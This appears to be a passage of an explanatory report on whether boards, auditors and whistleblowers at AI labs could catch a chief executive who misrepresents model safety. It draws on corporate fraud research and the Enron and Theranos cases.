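# Can AI lab governance detect and constrain a deceptive leader?

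## What a check on a deceptive leader has to do

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each lab runs many of the safety tests on its own models and decides how much to publish about the results. Directors, investors, governments and the public therefore learn much of what they know about a model's dangers from the company that sells it. If a lab's chief executive misrepresented those dangers, someone independent would have to notice, establish the facts and take action that lasted. The subject of this report is whether present arrangements could manage that. The question drew wide attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job within days. Asking it doesn't presume that any current leader is dishonest, because checks are a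 normal precaution even when nobody is under suspicion.

AI lab governance is part of corporate governance, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes as the relationships between a company's management, board, shareholders and stakeholders. Most research on how these relationships fail is about money. A safety claim, by contrast, is a statement about how dangerous a model is, what tests or approvals it has passed, what incidents have occurred, or what safeguards exist. But largely the same people, with the same powers, would have to catch a false safety claim, so the research on financial failures is a reasonable place to start.

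### Who oversees a chief executive

Investors fund a company in exchange for shares, but they do not run it. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs the many American companies incorporated in that state, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who do. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide to that law, describes stockholders as entrusting their capital to directors and bearing the risk. Stockholders' main power is their vote, since the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director with or without cause.

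The board is a small group that meets a few times a year. The economist Michael Jensen wrote in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and Control Systems* (1993) that its job is to hire, fire and pay the chief executive, and to give high-level advice. The chief executive runs the company from day to day, and nearly everyone else in it reports to that person, directly or indirectly. Some AI labs add another layer, such as a charity or a group of trustees that chooses directors, but the people in that layer need information too.

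Directors get most of their information from the person they oversee. Jensen observed that the chief executive almost always sets the board's agenda and decides what it reads, which hampers even very able directors. He was writing about large American companies three decades ago, and directors' workload has grown since. Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026), in *Board Overload*, found that a typical board still has about ten members and meets about eight times a year, though its duties now include areas such as cybersecurity and climate risk. Directors of large companies receive hundreds of pages of dense reading before meetings. At the 24 largest companies in the S&P 500 index, the yearly total of board and committee meetings fell from about 38 in 2015 to about 35 in 2023. Directors therefore have little time to question a technical report on an AI model, and may not know what to ask.

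Researchers rarely get to observe board meetings, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, studied the board minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Directors were given only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed. They disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time and asked for more information on 8% of issues. Still, in 63% of meetings they asked for something, took an initiative or declined to vote with the chief executive. Four chief executives left during the period, and the minutes showed that the board had forced out at least two of them, though no public record did. The percentages may not carry over to a Californian start-up, but the general pattern probably does. Directors can act, but they usually rely on management's account of the situation.

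Delaware law allows for this dependence by fully protecting directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. Without a rule like this, few sensible people would join a board. But the rule also means that directors whom management has fooled are usually safe from liability, so they have less reason to investigate.

The auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines the company's financial statements. It does not normally assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Even in the financial statements, it may miss deception by the company's leaders. The IAASB sets international auditing standards, and its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which covers fraud and applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, requires auditors to seek "reasonable assurance", meaning a high but not absolute level. The IAASB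 adds that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by employees, because managers can alter records, present false information, or override the controls that would catch a subordinate.

### Deception and four things that resemble it

*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can deceive by saying something false, by saying something true that implies a falsehood, or by staying silent. The attempt has to succeed, so a leader has not deceived a board that didn't believe the story. A deceptive leader is therefore a chief executive or founder who knowingly creates a false belief about safety in those who oversee the company.

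A leader can deceive a board without saying anything false. Suppose a lab's rules forbid the release of any model that fails a test of whether it would help people make biological weapons. The chief executive knows that the newest model failed, but she tells the board that "the biology testing is complete". The directors conclude that the model passed, as she intended.

The chief executive would not be deceiving the board if the story were slightly different. If an engineer tested last year's model by mistake and she reported its pass in good faith, that would be an error, even though the board would have the same false belief and the public would face the same danger. If she told the board about the failure and sincerely but wrongly said that her engineers would fix it within a fortnight, she would be too optimistic. If she said that a government partner had classified the results and that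 she would not discuss them, she would be secretive, but the directors would at least know that she was withholding information. She could also break a promise without deceiving anyone. In January she might promise outside testers six weeks with every new model, and mean it, but in June, with a competitor about to launch, give them one week and tell the board so. The promise would have been deceptive if she had never intended to keep it.

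These distinctions are harder to draw in a real company, and optimism is the hardest to tell apart from deception. Schrand and Zechman's *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (2011) examined 49 firms that had faced enforcement action from the American securities regulator over their accounts. In just over a quarter, including Enron and Tyco, the evidence was consistent with an intent to defraud. In the rest, executives seem to have started with an optimistic misstatement that was fairly small and possibly unintentional, then made larger ones when results were poor. The sample contains only firms that the regulator caught, so the proportions among undetected cases could be quite different. Still, it is easy to imagine the same sequence in a lab. Suppose a chief executive promises the board a fix within two weeks. After a month she has no fix, and must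 choose between admitting it and letting the board go on believing her. If she lets them believe her, she becomes a deceptive leader, though a check two weeks earlier would have found only that she was mistaken.

The narrower definition here requires knowledge, so it excludes a chief executive who assures the board that the safeguards work without having checked and without any belief about whether they do. Some philosophers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy count this as deception because the speaker does not believe the claim. A board might also have good reason to dismiss this leader, but for recklessness rather than deception.

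In each of these examples, state of mind distinguishes deception from similar conduct. Intent is likewise the primary factor that separates fraud from error under the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American audit standard on fraud, and auditors leave the legal finding of fraud to others. An auditor or a safety tester can show that a statement was false, but showing that the chief executive knew it was false takes a different kind of evidence, such as an email, a meeting note or a witness.

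### Detection, proof and constraint

A check on a deceptive leader has to complete three steps. The first is detection, which means a warning reaches someone independent of the leader. The second is proof, which means establishing the facts. The third is constraint, which means taking action that lasts. The invented lab can fail at any of these steps.

Twenty people at the lab may know that the model failed its test, but if they all report to the chief executive and none of them tells a director, the board has not detected the problem.

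Suppose one of them sends a director an anonymous message. The director asks the chief executive, who says the test had a bug and produces a slide about it. Without the test logs and someone able to read them, the director can't check that explanation. A board may not legally need proof to dismiss a chief executive. Delaware's statute leaves the terms on which officers serve to the bylaws or the board, and doesn't require a finding of wrongdoing before a dismissal. In practice, though, a director has to persuade colleagues first, and afterwards the staff and the investors, all of whom will want to know what the chief executive did.

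Suppose the directors get the logs and order that the model stay unreleased until it passes. This would constrain the chief executive without dismissing them, as would moving the safety team out of their reporting line. But shareholders allied with the chief executive later vote out two directors, and the new majority lifts the order. The model then goes on sale even though the board had been warned and knew the facts.

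### An illustrative calculation

A check works only if all three steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply and the check is less likely to succeed than any single step. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI labs.

Suppose a leader is deceiving the board, and four channels might carry a warning: a safety team that reports to directors, an outside tester, a staff hotline, and an investor with a right to see documents. If each has a 30% chance of doing so and the channels are independent, the chance that none does is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The chance of at least one warning is therefore about 76%, compared with 30% for a single channel.

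Suppose that all four channels rely on the same internal test results, and that the leader has a 50% chance of keeping those results from everyone. The 76% chance of detection then applies only half the time, however many channels there are, so the overall chance falls to 38%. Suppose also that there is a 60% chance of proving the case once a warning arrives, and a 50% chance that the action holds once the facts are clear.

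| Stage reached | Four independent channels | Leader may block all four at once |
|---|---|---|
| A warning gets through | 76% | 38% |
| Someone also establishes the facts | 46% | 23% |
| Action also lasts | 23% | 11% |

So a company with four separate safeguards would stop this leader about one time in nine. Adding more safeguards would help little. Doubling them to eight would raise detection only from 38% to 47%, and no number of them could raise it above 50%, because they all fail together when the leader withholds the test results. Reducing the leader's chance of blocking them from 50% to 25% would raise detection to 57% with the original four. A hotline, a tester and a committee that all rely on the same summary from the chief executive's office provide little more protection than a single safeguard.

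For this reason, auditors learned to seek evidence from sources other than management. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources*, a summary by the American audit regulator, lists ways to corroborate what managers tell an auditor: confirmation from third parties, documents from independent sources, and a specialist hired by the auditor. The regulator's standards also require auditors to make their choice of procedures partly unpredictable, for example by carrying some out unannounced. The equivalent in a lab would be a tester who takes results from the raw logs on a day the tester chooses.

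Like shared information, the leader's power over appointments is a common cause of failure, and it can weaken all three steps together. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) found that companies were more likely to commit fraud, and the fraud was less likely to come to light, when the chief executive had appointed many of the current top executives and directors. When the fraud did come to light, the chief executive was less likely to lose the job. To test whether appointments were the cause, Khanna and colleagues used events that change a chief executive's circle for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as the deaths of executives and directors, and the result held. Ties from an old employer or university mostly made no significant difference to detection or dismissal. Among the standard monitoring arrangements they examined, only an independent audit committee (the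 directors who supervise the accounts and the auditor) offset the effect of appointments.

These estimates are uncertain because they can include undetected frauds only by inference. But if the finding is even roughly right, the table above overstates how well a company can check a leader who picked the board. The table keeps the chances of proof and of lasting action at 60% and 50% whether or not the leader can block the channels, but a leader who can block them would probably lower those chances too.

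### The cost of accusing an honest leader

A check that is easily triggered will also act against leaders who have deceived nobody. Accounting researchers have faced this problem for decades while building statistical models to detect fraud in company accounts. The Kelley School of Business, where one of those researchers teaches, gives an example. Suppose 60 of 10,000 listed firms are committing fraud. The newer models would catch 42 of them but would also wrongly flag 3,976 honest firms, so only about one flagged firm in a hundred would be guilty. This happens even though the models are not especially bad. Fraud is so rare that even a modest error rate among honest firms produces far more false flags than correct ones.

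In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (2021), Beneish and Vorst compared seven such models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each additional fraud they caught. All seven were too costly for auditors, who must investigate every firm a model flags. Several were worth using for regulators, who can choose how many investigations to open and whose mistaken suspicions do firms relatively little harm. So how many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the person a check names.

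The same holds for chief executives. If each of the four channels has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest leader, and the channels are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 19%. Combining channels therefore increases false alarms as well as detection. Among 100 leaders of whom ten are deceptive (an invented proportion), the channels would produce warnings about roughly eight deceptive leaders and 17 honest ones. A board that dismissed leaders on a warning alone would remove about two honest leaders for each deceptive one. It would also let any executive who wanted the top job force the leader out by raising an alarm, and teach staff to take the next alarm less seriously.

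If an inquiry cleared 95% of the honest leaders and proved the case against 60% of the deceptive ones, about one honest leader and four or five deceptive ones would face dismissal. Three deceptive leaders would keep their jobs, and a dangerous model might go on sale before the inquiry ended. A board can reduce that risk by holding back the release during the inquiry, which would set an honest leader back a few weeks rather than end their career.

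## How often corporate fraud is caught, and by whom

The probabilities in the calculations above are illustrative, but economists and accountants have estimated some of the real ones for financial fraud. Their studies cover who first exposes a fraud, how long it lasts, how often the chief executive takes part and, with more guesswork, how much fraud is never discovered.

### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traces how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 became public. It starts from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits under federal securities law. Law firms file such a suit after almost any sharp fall in a big company's share price, so the list probably includes nearly every serious fraud that became public, along with many suits that have no merit. The study therefore keeps only American companies with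 assets of at least $750 million, and excludes cases that a judge dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. The remaining companies almost never admitted wrongdoing when they settled, so some of these alleged frauds may have been gross negligence or mistakes.

For each case, the economists read about 800 news articles to work out who had set the exposure in motion. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates they chose, so they had probably found the right moment in most cases. It is harder to be sure that they found the right person, because if an employee had secretly tipped off a reporter, they would have credited the media.

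In about a third of cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually around a change of management or a financial crisis. Others exposed the remaining 152. They included short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
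| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

These figures come from the October 2009 manuscript of a paper published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. In an earlier version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), employees exposed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the SEC 6%. In both versions, each group exposed less than a fifth of the frauds. In the 2009 manuscript, auditors and the SEC together exposed about as many as employees did, even though most employees, unlike auditors and the SEC, aren't expected to look for misstatements as part of their job.

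Dyck and colleagues think this is because employees, analysts and industry regulators (bodies that supervise a particular trade, such as pharmaceuticals) come across evidence while doing other work, while the SEC or a law firm has to go looking for it. Inside access seemed to matter less in the biggest cases. When the economists weighted each case by the size of its fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%, perhaps because a reporter gains more from exposing a famous company.

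After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, a new standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of the frauds caught rose from 6% to 24%. The SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. The data end in 2004, too early to tell whether auditors had permanently improved or were only more cautious for a couple of years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave new protection to employees who reported fraud, but the economists found no evidence that this protection had any effect.

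Employees also exposed many of the frauds in a more recent and much broader dataset. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey of fraud investigators by their professional association, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, while internal auditors found 15% and external auditors no more than 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds.

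Investigators chose which cases to submit to the survey, so it is not a random sample. In 90% of the cases, someone stole or misused the employer's property, and senior managers usually want to catch people who do that. Whistleblowers who told a person instead of using a hotline most often went to their direct supervisor (32%). That makes sense if a colleague is falsifying expenses, but much less sense if the chief executive is committing the fraud.

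### Paying whistleblowers

Exposing a fraud tends to damage one's career. Of the employee whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. More than a third of all the employee whistleblowers had concealed their identity. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client around the same time, compared with about 15% of auditors when somebody else exposed it. These people all chose to speak, so those who kept quiet would probably have suffered more for speaking.

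When a company defrauds the US government, the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf (a *qui tam* suit) and keep 15% to 30% of whatever the government recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees in that industry are more likely to qualify for this reward. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in the sample, compared with 14% of the frauds in other industries.

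The economists tested some of the other ways health care differs from other industries. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to come forward. Companies with fewer layers of management had more employee whistleblowers, but the difference between health care and other industries remained after accounting for that. The economists also checked whether rewards encourage baseless accusations, and found that a smaller proportion of suits was frivolous in health care than elsewhere. This test is indirect because it counted weak lawsuits by shareholders, not weak claims by whistleblowers.

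These samples are small. The percentages imply fewer than ten employee whistleblowers in roughly 20 health-care cases, and the average reward of $46.7 million comes from three settled suits, which paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after five to ten years. In their summary of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales nonetheless argued for extending such rewards to corporate fraud in general, and the gap between 41% and 14% is large enough to take the idea seriously. But the reward is a share of the money recovered, so a whistleblower would receive nothing if a lab's chief executive lied about a biology test and the government lost no money as a result.

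### How much fraud nobody catches

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud never becomes public. In 2001 Andersen also audited about a fifth of all large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists, investors and short sellers also paid closer attention to these companies. Nobody had expected this scrutiny, so it could not have affected how much fraud the companies had already committed.

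The method compares former Andersen clients with other large companies. If both groups committed fraud at the same rate, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then the share of those clients with an exposed fraud is the true rate for both groups. Dividing the other companies' exposure rate by this true rate gives the proportion of fraud that ordinary scrutiny catches.

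The calculation is easiest to follow for restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts. The study's totals, which exclude clerical errors, imply that by the end of 2003, misreporting from before the scandal had come to light at 51 of 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so ordinary scrutiny caught about a third of the misreporting. The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors helped to expose, but this rests on only 21 cases. Combining the two measures gave a best estimate of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

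The last step is to estimate total fraud from detected fraud. In an average year between 1998 and early 2005, 3.39% of large listed companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. If these were 33.2% of all the large listed companies committing fraud, the total was 3.39% ÷ 0.332, or about 10.2%. So among 1,000 such companies, about 102 would be committing fraud in a given year, of which 34 would eventually be exposed and 68 would not. The confidence interval for the total runs from 7% to 14%.

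Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures of actual or likely fraud before the scandal, and Andersen's clients looked no worse on any of them. This matters because if they had been worse to begin with, ordinary scrutiny would look weaker than it is. In 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, the two groups' rates of exposure did not differ significantly. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients is almost certainly false, but any frauds that the new auditors and journalists missed would make the true total higher than 10%.

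The final step, dividing 3.39% by 0.33, is more debatable because the 3.39% covers all securities fraud, including failures to disclose things that have little to do with bookkeeping, while the 0.33 comes from accounting problems. Using the ratio for all securities fraud, 0.47, would reduce the total to 7.2%. The economists preferred 0.33 because a new auditor is unlikely to uncover, say, a price-fixing agreement, so 0.47 probably overstates how much of this wider fraud is caught. Their choice seems reasonable, but it is a judgement.

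The estimate has also changed between drafts. In the 2014 draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. Most of the other estimates reviewed in the 2023 paper fall between 10% and 18%, though their methods and definitions differ. One company in ten is probably a fair working figure, though it may be low.

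Together, the two studies suggest that any one group catches only a small share of frauds. Employees exposed about 26 of the 216 known frauds, or 12%. If known frauds are a third of the total, employees exposed about 4% of all frauds. Boards may stop more frauds than these data can show, because a fraud that a board stops early and quietly leaves no lawsuit for researchers to count.

### Fraud by chief executives

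Chief executives and finance chiefs are involved in most of the accounting frauds that the SEC pursues. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined all 347 such cases from 1998 to 2007 for COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of cases, the finance chief in 65%, and at least one of them in 89%, up from 83% in the previous decade.

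These are allegations, and the SEC may prefer cases it expects to win. Within two years of the SEC's last action in a case, prosecutors had charged 21% of the chief executives, and courts had convicted 64% of those charged. About 13% of the chief executives were therefore convicted, though more may have been guilty.

Frauds by senior people also last longer. In the ACFE survey, the median fraud by an owner or executive lasted 23 months before anyone detected it, compared with 14 months for managers and 8 for other employees. The median loss was $475,000 for owners and executives and $50,000 for employees. The accounting frauds that Beasley and colleagues studied had a median length of 24 months, long enough for a lab to release several generations of models.

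Beasley and colleagues found that the boards of fraudulent companies mostly looked like those of similar companies with no known fraud. Almost all the companies in both groups had an audit committee, which on average had about three members and met nearly four times a year. Auditors gave virtually all the fraudulent companies a clean opinion on their last set of false accounts. The two groups differed more clearly in how often they changed auditors. Between their last honest accounts and their last false ones, 26% of the fraudulent companies changed auditor, compared with 12% of the others over the same period.

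In COSO's earlier study, which covered 1987 to 1997, the boards of fraudulent companies consisted mainly of managers and of outsiders with special ties to the company, and a quarter of the companies had no audit committee (Journal of Accountancy, 1999). In the 1990s, fraudulent companies still had more managers on their boards than similar companies did. The main American stock exchanges tightened their rules on boards in 2000, and for frauds that began between 2001 and 2004 the difference had disappeared.

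Independent directors may still prevent fraud, but once nearly every company has them, comparing companies can't show how much. Either way, an outsider can't learn much about a chief executive's honesty by checking whether the board meets the formal requirements.

### Directors and executives whom the chief executive chose

A director can meet a stock exchange's definition of independence and still owe the seat to the chief executive. Khanna and colleagues measured this tie as the share of top executives and directors who had joined during the chief executive's tenure. They concluded that these appointments hinder detection and dismissal and make it easier to organise people to carry out a fraud.

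After a fraud came to light, a chief executive who had appointed all four of the other top executives was 30% less likely to lose the job than one who had appointed none of them (reported in CPA Practice Advisor, 2013). The study covered listed American companies from 1996 to 2006.

*CEO Network Centrality and the Likelihood of Financial Reporting Fraud* reports that, in a large sample of listed American companies, chief executives who were more central in the wider business network were less likely to be involved in reporting fraud. Being well connected is therefore not in itself a warning sign. Perhaps well-connected chief executives have more reputation to lose. It may also matter that their friends at other companies, unlike their subordinates, don't depend on them for their jobs.

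It is unclear how far the finding on appointments applies to founders. A founder who still runs the company will have appointed nearly everyone in it, honest or not, so the measure can hardly distinguish between founders. The risk may still apply to them, since a founder's executives have the same reasons for loyalty as those appointed by any other chief executive.

### Which of these people could expose an AI lab

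Most of this evidence, apart from the ACFE survey, concerns accounting fraud at listed companies, and some of the people who expose such fraud would be missing at a lab or would have little relevant information. A lab whose shares don't trade publicly has no short sellers and few analysts, and those two groups exposed more than a quarter of the 152 frauds in the table. At a listed lab, they would mainly study its financial reports, which would contain little about a failed safety test. An industry regulator can come across a problem only if it already has the right to inspect the company. That leaves employees and the media, who together exposed 30% of the frauds.

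The American samples also depend on harm to investors. A false safety claim that never affected the share price would probably not have led to a shareholder lawsuit, so it would not appear in the data even if the public later learned of it.

The frauds most like a false safety claim may be those in which a company kept quiet about something outside its accounts. According to Dyck and colleagues, about 35% of the frauds in their original sample involved a failure to tell investors about an underlying breach of the law. In one of these, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with a rival. Sotheby's had broken no accounting rule, and a better audit would probably not have uncovered the price-fixing. The case came out because the Justice Department had spent a long time investigating the art trade. If a chief executive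 hid a failed weapons test from the board, it would probably come out in a similar way, through someone who had run the test or examined the model independently.

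## How four frauds got past boards, auditors and investors

Enron, Theranos, Wirecard and Volkswagen each had a board, and each had outsiders whose job was to check some of what it claimed. Courts, official inquiries and reporters have since worked out in detail how those checks failed, so each case shows clearly how a false claim can get past people who ought to question it. The companies differed in whom they misled. Enron's directors approved much of what later ruined the company, while Volkswagen's engineers deceived regulators and its chief executive has denied knowing about it.

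### Enron's directors

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Its accounts had made it look more profitable and less indebted than it was, largely through deals with partnerships it treated as independent businesses. Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, ran two of the most important partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, so he had an interest in both sides of each deal. Fastow later pleaded guilty to conspiracy. In 2006 a jury convicted Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president and briefly its chief executive, and Kenneth Lay, its chairman and chief executive for most of the period. Lay died before he could appeal, so a judge vacated his conviction.

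Enron used a group of deals called the Raptors to hide losses on its investments. Companies often hedge an investment, which means paying an outsider to bear the loss if it falls in value. Suppose Enron owned shares worth $100 million and they fell to $60 million. With a real hedge, a bank might pay Enron the missing $40 million. In a Raptor, a shell company owed the $40 million, and its main asset was Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect promising to pay itself. Enron still recorded a gain that cancelled out the loss.

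Accounting rules let Enron keep such a company off its books if an independent owner controlled it and put up at least 3% of its assets. LJM2 served as that owner for the Raptors. It put $30 million into each Raptor and took out about $40 million within six months. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) found in *Report of Investigation*, an inquiry for Enron's own board, that the Raptors supplied more than 80% of the pre-tax earnings Enron reported for the second half of 2000. When Enron's share price and the value of its investments both fell, the Raptors could no longer pay Enron.

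The directors were well qualified to notice this. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, and another member was a chartered accountant. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), found that they asked for very little. Full board meetings usually lasted an hour or two. Directors had regular contact with fewer than a dozen senior officers, did not routinely meet without management, and could recall only two times in many years when anyone had voted against a proposal.

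Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from businesses that dealt with the company, and in June 1999 Lay asked the board to make an exception for Fastow. Management faxed the proposal to directors three days before a one-hour telephone meeting. The directors approved it at that meeting, where they also considered a share split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. Fastow proposed LJM2 that October and evidently expected approval, because the bank marketing it to investors issued the sales document one day after the board voted. One director received the document in the post and threw it away unread. It named two of Fastow's subordinates as fellow principals, although neither had permission to take part.

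The board required two senior officers, and later Skilling as well, to approve every deal with Fastow's partnerships, and it required the audit committee to review the deals each year. In February 2000 the committee spent at most half an hour on its review, using a single sheet of paper that listed eight deals and described each in ten words or fewer. Most of the approval forms were only a few pages long, but no committee member ever asked to see one.

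When Powers and colleagues examined the forms, they found that some were missing or unsigned, and that the boxes certifying that a deal met the board's conditions were pre-ticked. In at least 13 deals, the people negotiating for Enron reported to Fastow. Fastow had told directors that every deal needed Skilling's approval, but Skilling told the inquiry that he had little or no role in the deals. The directors also agreed that a committee should check how much Fastow was earning from the partnerships. Nobody asked him until October 2001, after newspapers had written about his earnings, which turned out to be more than $30 million.

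Arthur Andersen, the auditor, could have given the board an independent view. In February 1999 its partners showed the audit committee a one-page chart that rated several of Enron's accounting practices as high risk. In notes for the meeting, one partner wrote that many of the practices "push limits". According to the Senate subcommittee, no director objected or asked for a second opinion. Jaedicke did not recall hearing the phrase "push limits", and testified that Andersen usually expressed comfort with the accounts.

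Andersen approved those accounts every year. It earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, and it advised on some of the deals it audited. A senator asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said no, and added that auditors who admitted it would not last very long. In March 2001 Andersen removed a senior partner from his oversight role at Enron because Enron asked it to.

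C.E. Andrews, a managing partner at Andersen, dismissed the inquiry as a self-review that protected the directors by blaming others, CNN/Money reported in *Enron scathed in report* (2002). His complaint has some merit, since Herbert Winokur, one of the inquiry's three members, had chaired the board's finance committee. But Winokur took no part in the passages that judged the board, and those passages criticized it.

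All 13 directors whom the Senate's investigators interviewed denied that they had failed in their duties. Winokur testified that nobody could criticise them for failing to fix problems that others had concealed. Management had concealed some things from the board, including a transfer of more than $800 million in stock contracts to prop up the Raptors in March 2001. But the original Raptor presentation to the board had listed a fall in Enron's own share price as a key risk. A director with financial training should have recognised from this that the Raptors were not a normal hedge, yet the directors did not ask about it.

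### The inquiry into an Enron employee's warning

At least two Enron employees took their concerns to the top of the company. Jeff McMahon, the treasurer, reported to Fastow. According to notes he made for a meeting with Skilling in March 2000, he was under pressure to agree to deals he thought were against Enron's interests. Skilling remembered them discussing only McMahon's pay. McMahon soon accepted a transfer, and neither man told the board. McMahon's successor designed the first Raptor and shared in the profits of another Fastow partnership, which paid two employees $1 million each on stakes of $5,800.

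Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, wrote to Lay in August 2001, just after Skilling unexpectedly resigned. She feared that Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals" and singled out the Raptors. Lay and James Derrick, the company's top lawyer, handed the matter to Vinson & Elkins, Enron's usual law firm. The firm had worked on some of the deals, and Derrick was a former partner. CNN/Money (2002) reported that Watkins had warned Lay not to rely on the firm because of this conflict of interest.

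The lawyers described their instructions in a letter to Derrick, which Baird and Picker (2002) reprinted in *Understanding Enron's Transactions II*. They had agreed with him that they would not second-guess Andersen's accounting advice, analyse every transaction or interview anyone who had left Enron. Their only task was to decide whether Watkins had raised new facts that justified a broader investigation.

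Watkins mainly complained that Enron's accounting was wrong, but the lawyers had agreed not to examine it. Instead, they asked Enron's finance officers and Andersen's partners, who called it "creative and aggressive" but knew of no reason to think it improper. Watkins had also heard that Skilling had promised Fastow's partnerships would never lose money on a deal with Enron. When the lawyers asked Fastow, he denied it, and they noted that Watkins was repeating a rumour. They concluded that Enron did not need a broader investigation, although the deals had "bad cosmetics" and might lead to lawsuits. Their letter is dated 15 October 2001, and the next day Enron announced a $544 million charge against its earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, both connected with LJM2.

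Powers and colleagues judged that the scope and process of the lawyers' inquiry had largely predetermined its result. Powers's team had found the worst problems in the Raptors only by examining the deals in detail and discussing them with accountants, and the law firm had agreed not to do either. The Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins' Turn in the Enron Spotlight* reported the firm's position that it would have done nothing differently. The firm did do what its client had asked, and its letter stated the inquiry's limits.

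The outside directors did not see that letter until Enron was collapsing. At the directors' meeting in early October, the lawyers told them that an anonymous employee had raised concerns about Fastow's partnerships and that nothing worth pursuing had turned up. The directors later recalled that nobody had mentioned the Raptors. Lay was in the room and apparently did not correct the lawyers' account. None of the directors asked to read Watkins's letter or asked who had written it. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2002, a member listed others Watkins had told, including an Andersen partner, one of Enron's in-house lawyers and its head of human resources. None of them had taken her warning to the board.

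Instead, reporters revealed Fastow's profits and the scale of the hidden deals in October 2001. Most of the directors whom the Senate interviewed recalled learning about the $1.2 billion from the *Wall Street Journal*, and several called it the first event that made them realise Enron was in trouble.

### Theranos and its eminent directors

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a Californian start-up, in 2003. She claimed that its small machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, but the company ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. The SEC alleged in *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) that Holmes and Ramesh Balwani, the company's president, had raised more than $700 million through false or exaggerated statements.

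In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. A separate jury convicted Balwani on both kinds of charge. Holmes was sentenced to 135 months and Balwani to 155. Judge Nguyen's opinion for a federal appeals court, *USA v. Holmes* (2025), upheld the convictions, the sentences and an order to repay $452 million. She called the finger-prick promise a "mirage", according to CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*. Her amended opinion that December, *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes* (2025), reached the same result.

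By 2014 the board included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, as well as a former defence secretary, a retired admiral and two former senators. One of the senators had been a heart surgeon, but none of the directors specialised in laboratory testing. They could not easily have judged the machine themselves, and their reputations made other people less inclined to check it.

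The board might also have struggled to act on a warning. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, wrote in *Bad Blood* (2018) that an earlier group of directors decided in 2008 to replace Holmes, but she talked them out of it at a single meeting. She later held a majority of shareholder votes, which she gave up only in her 2018 settlement with the SEC. The settlement also included a $500,000 penalty and a ten-year ban on running a public company (KFF Health News, *Theranos CEO To Be Barred From Company, Pay $500K*).

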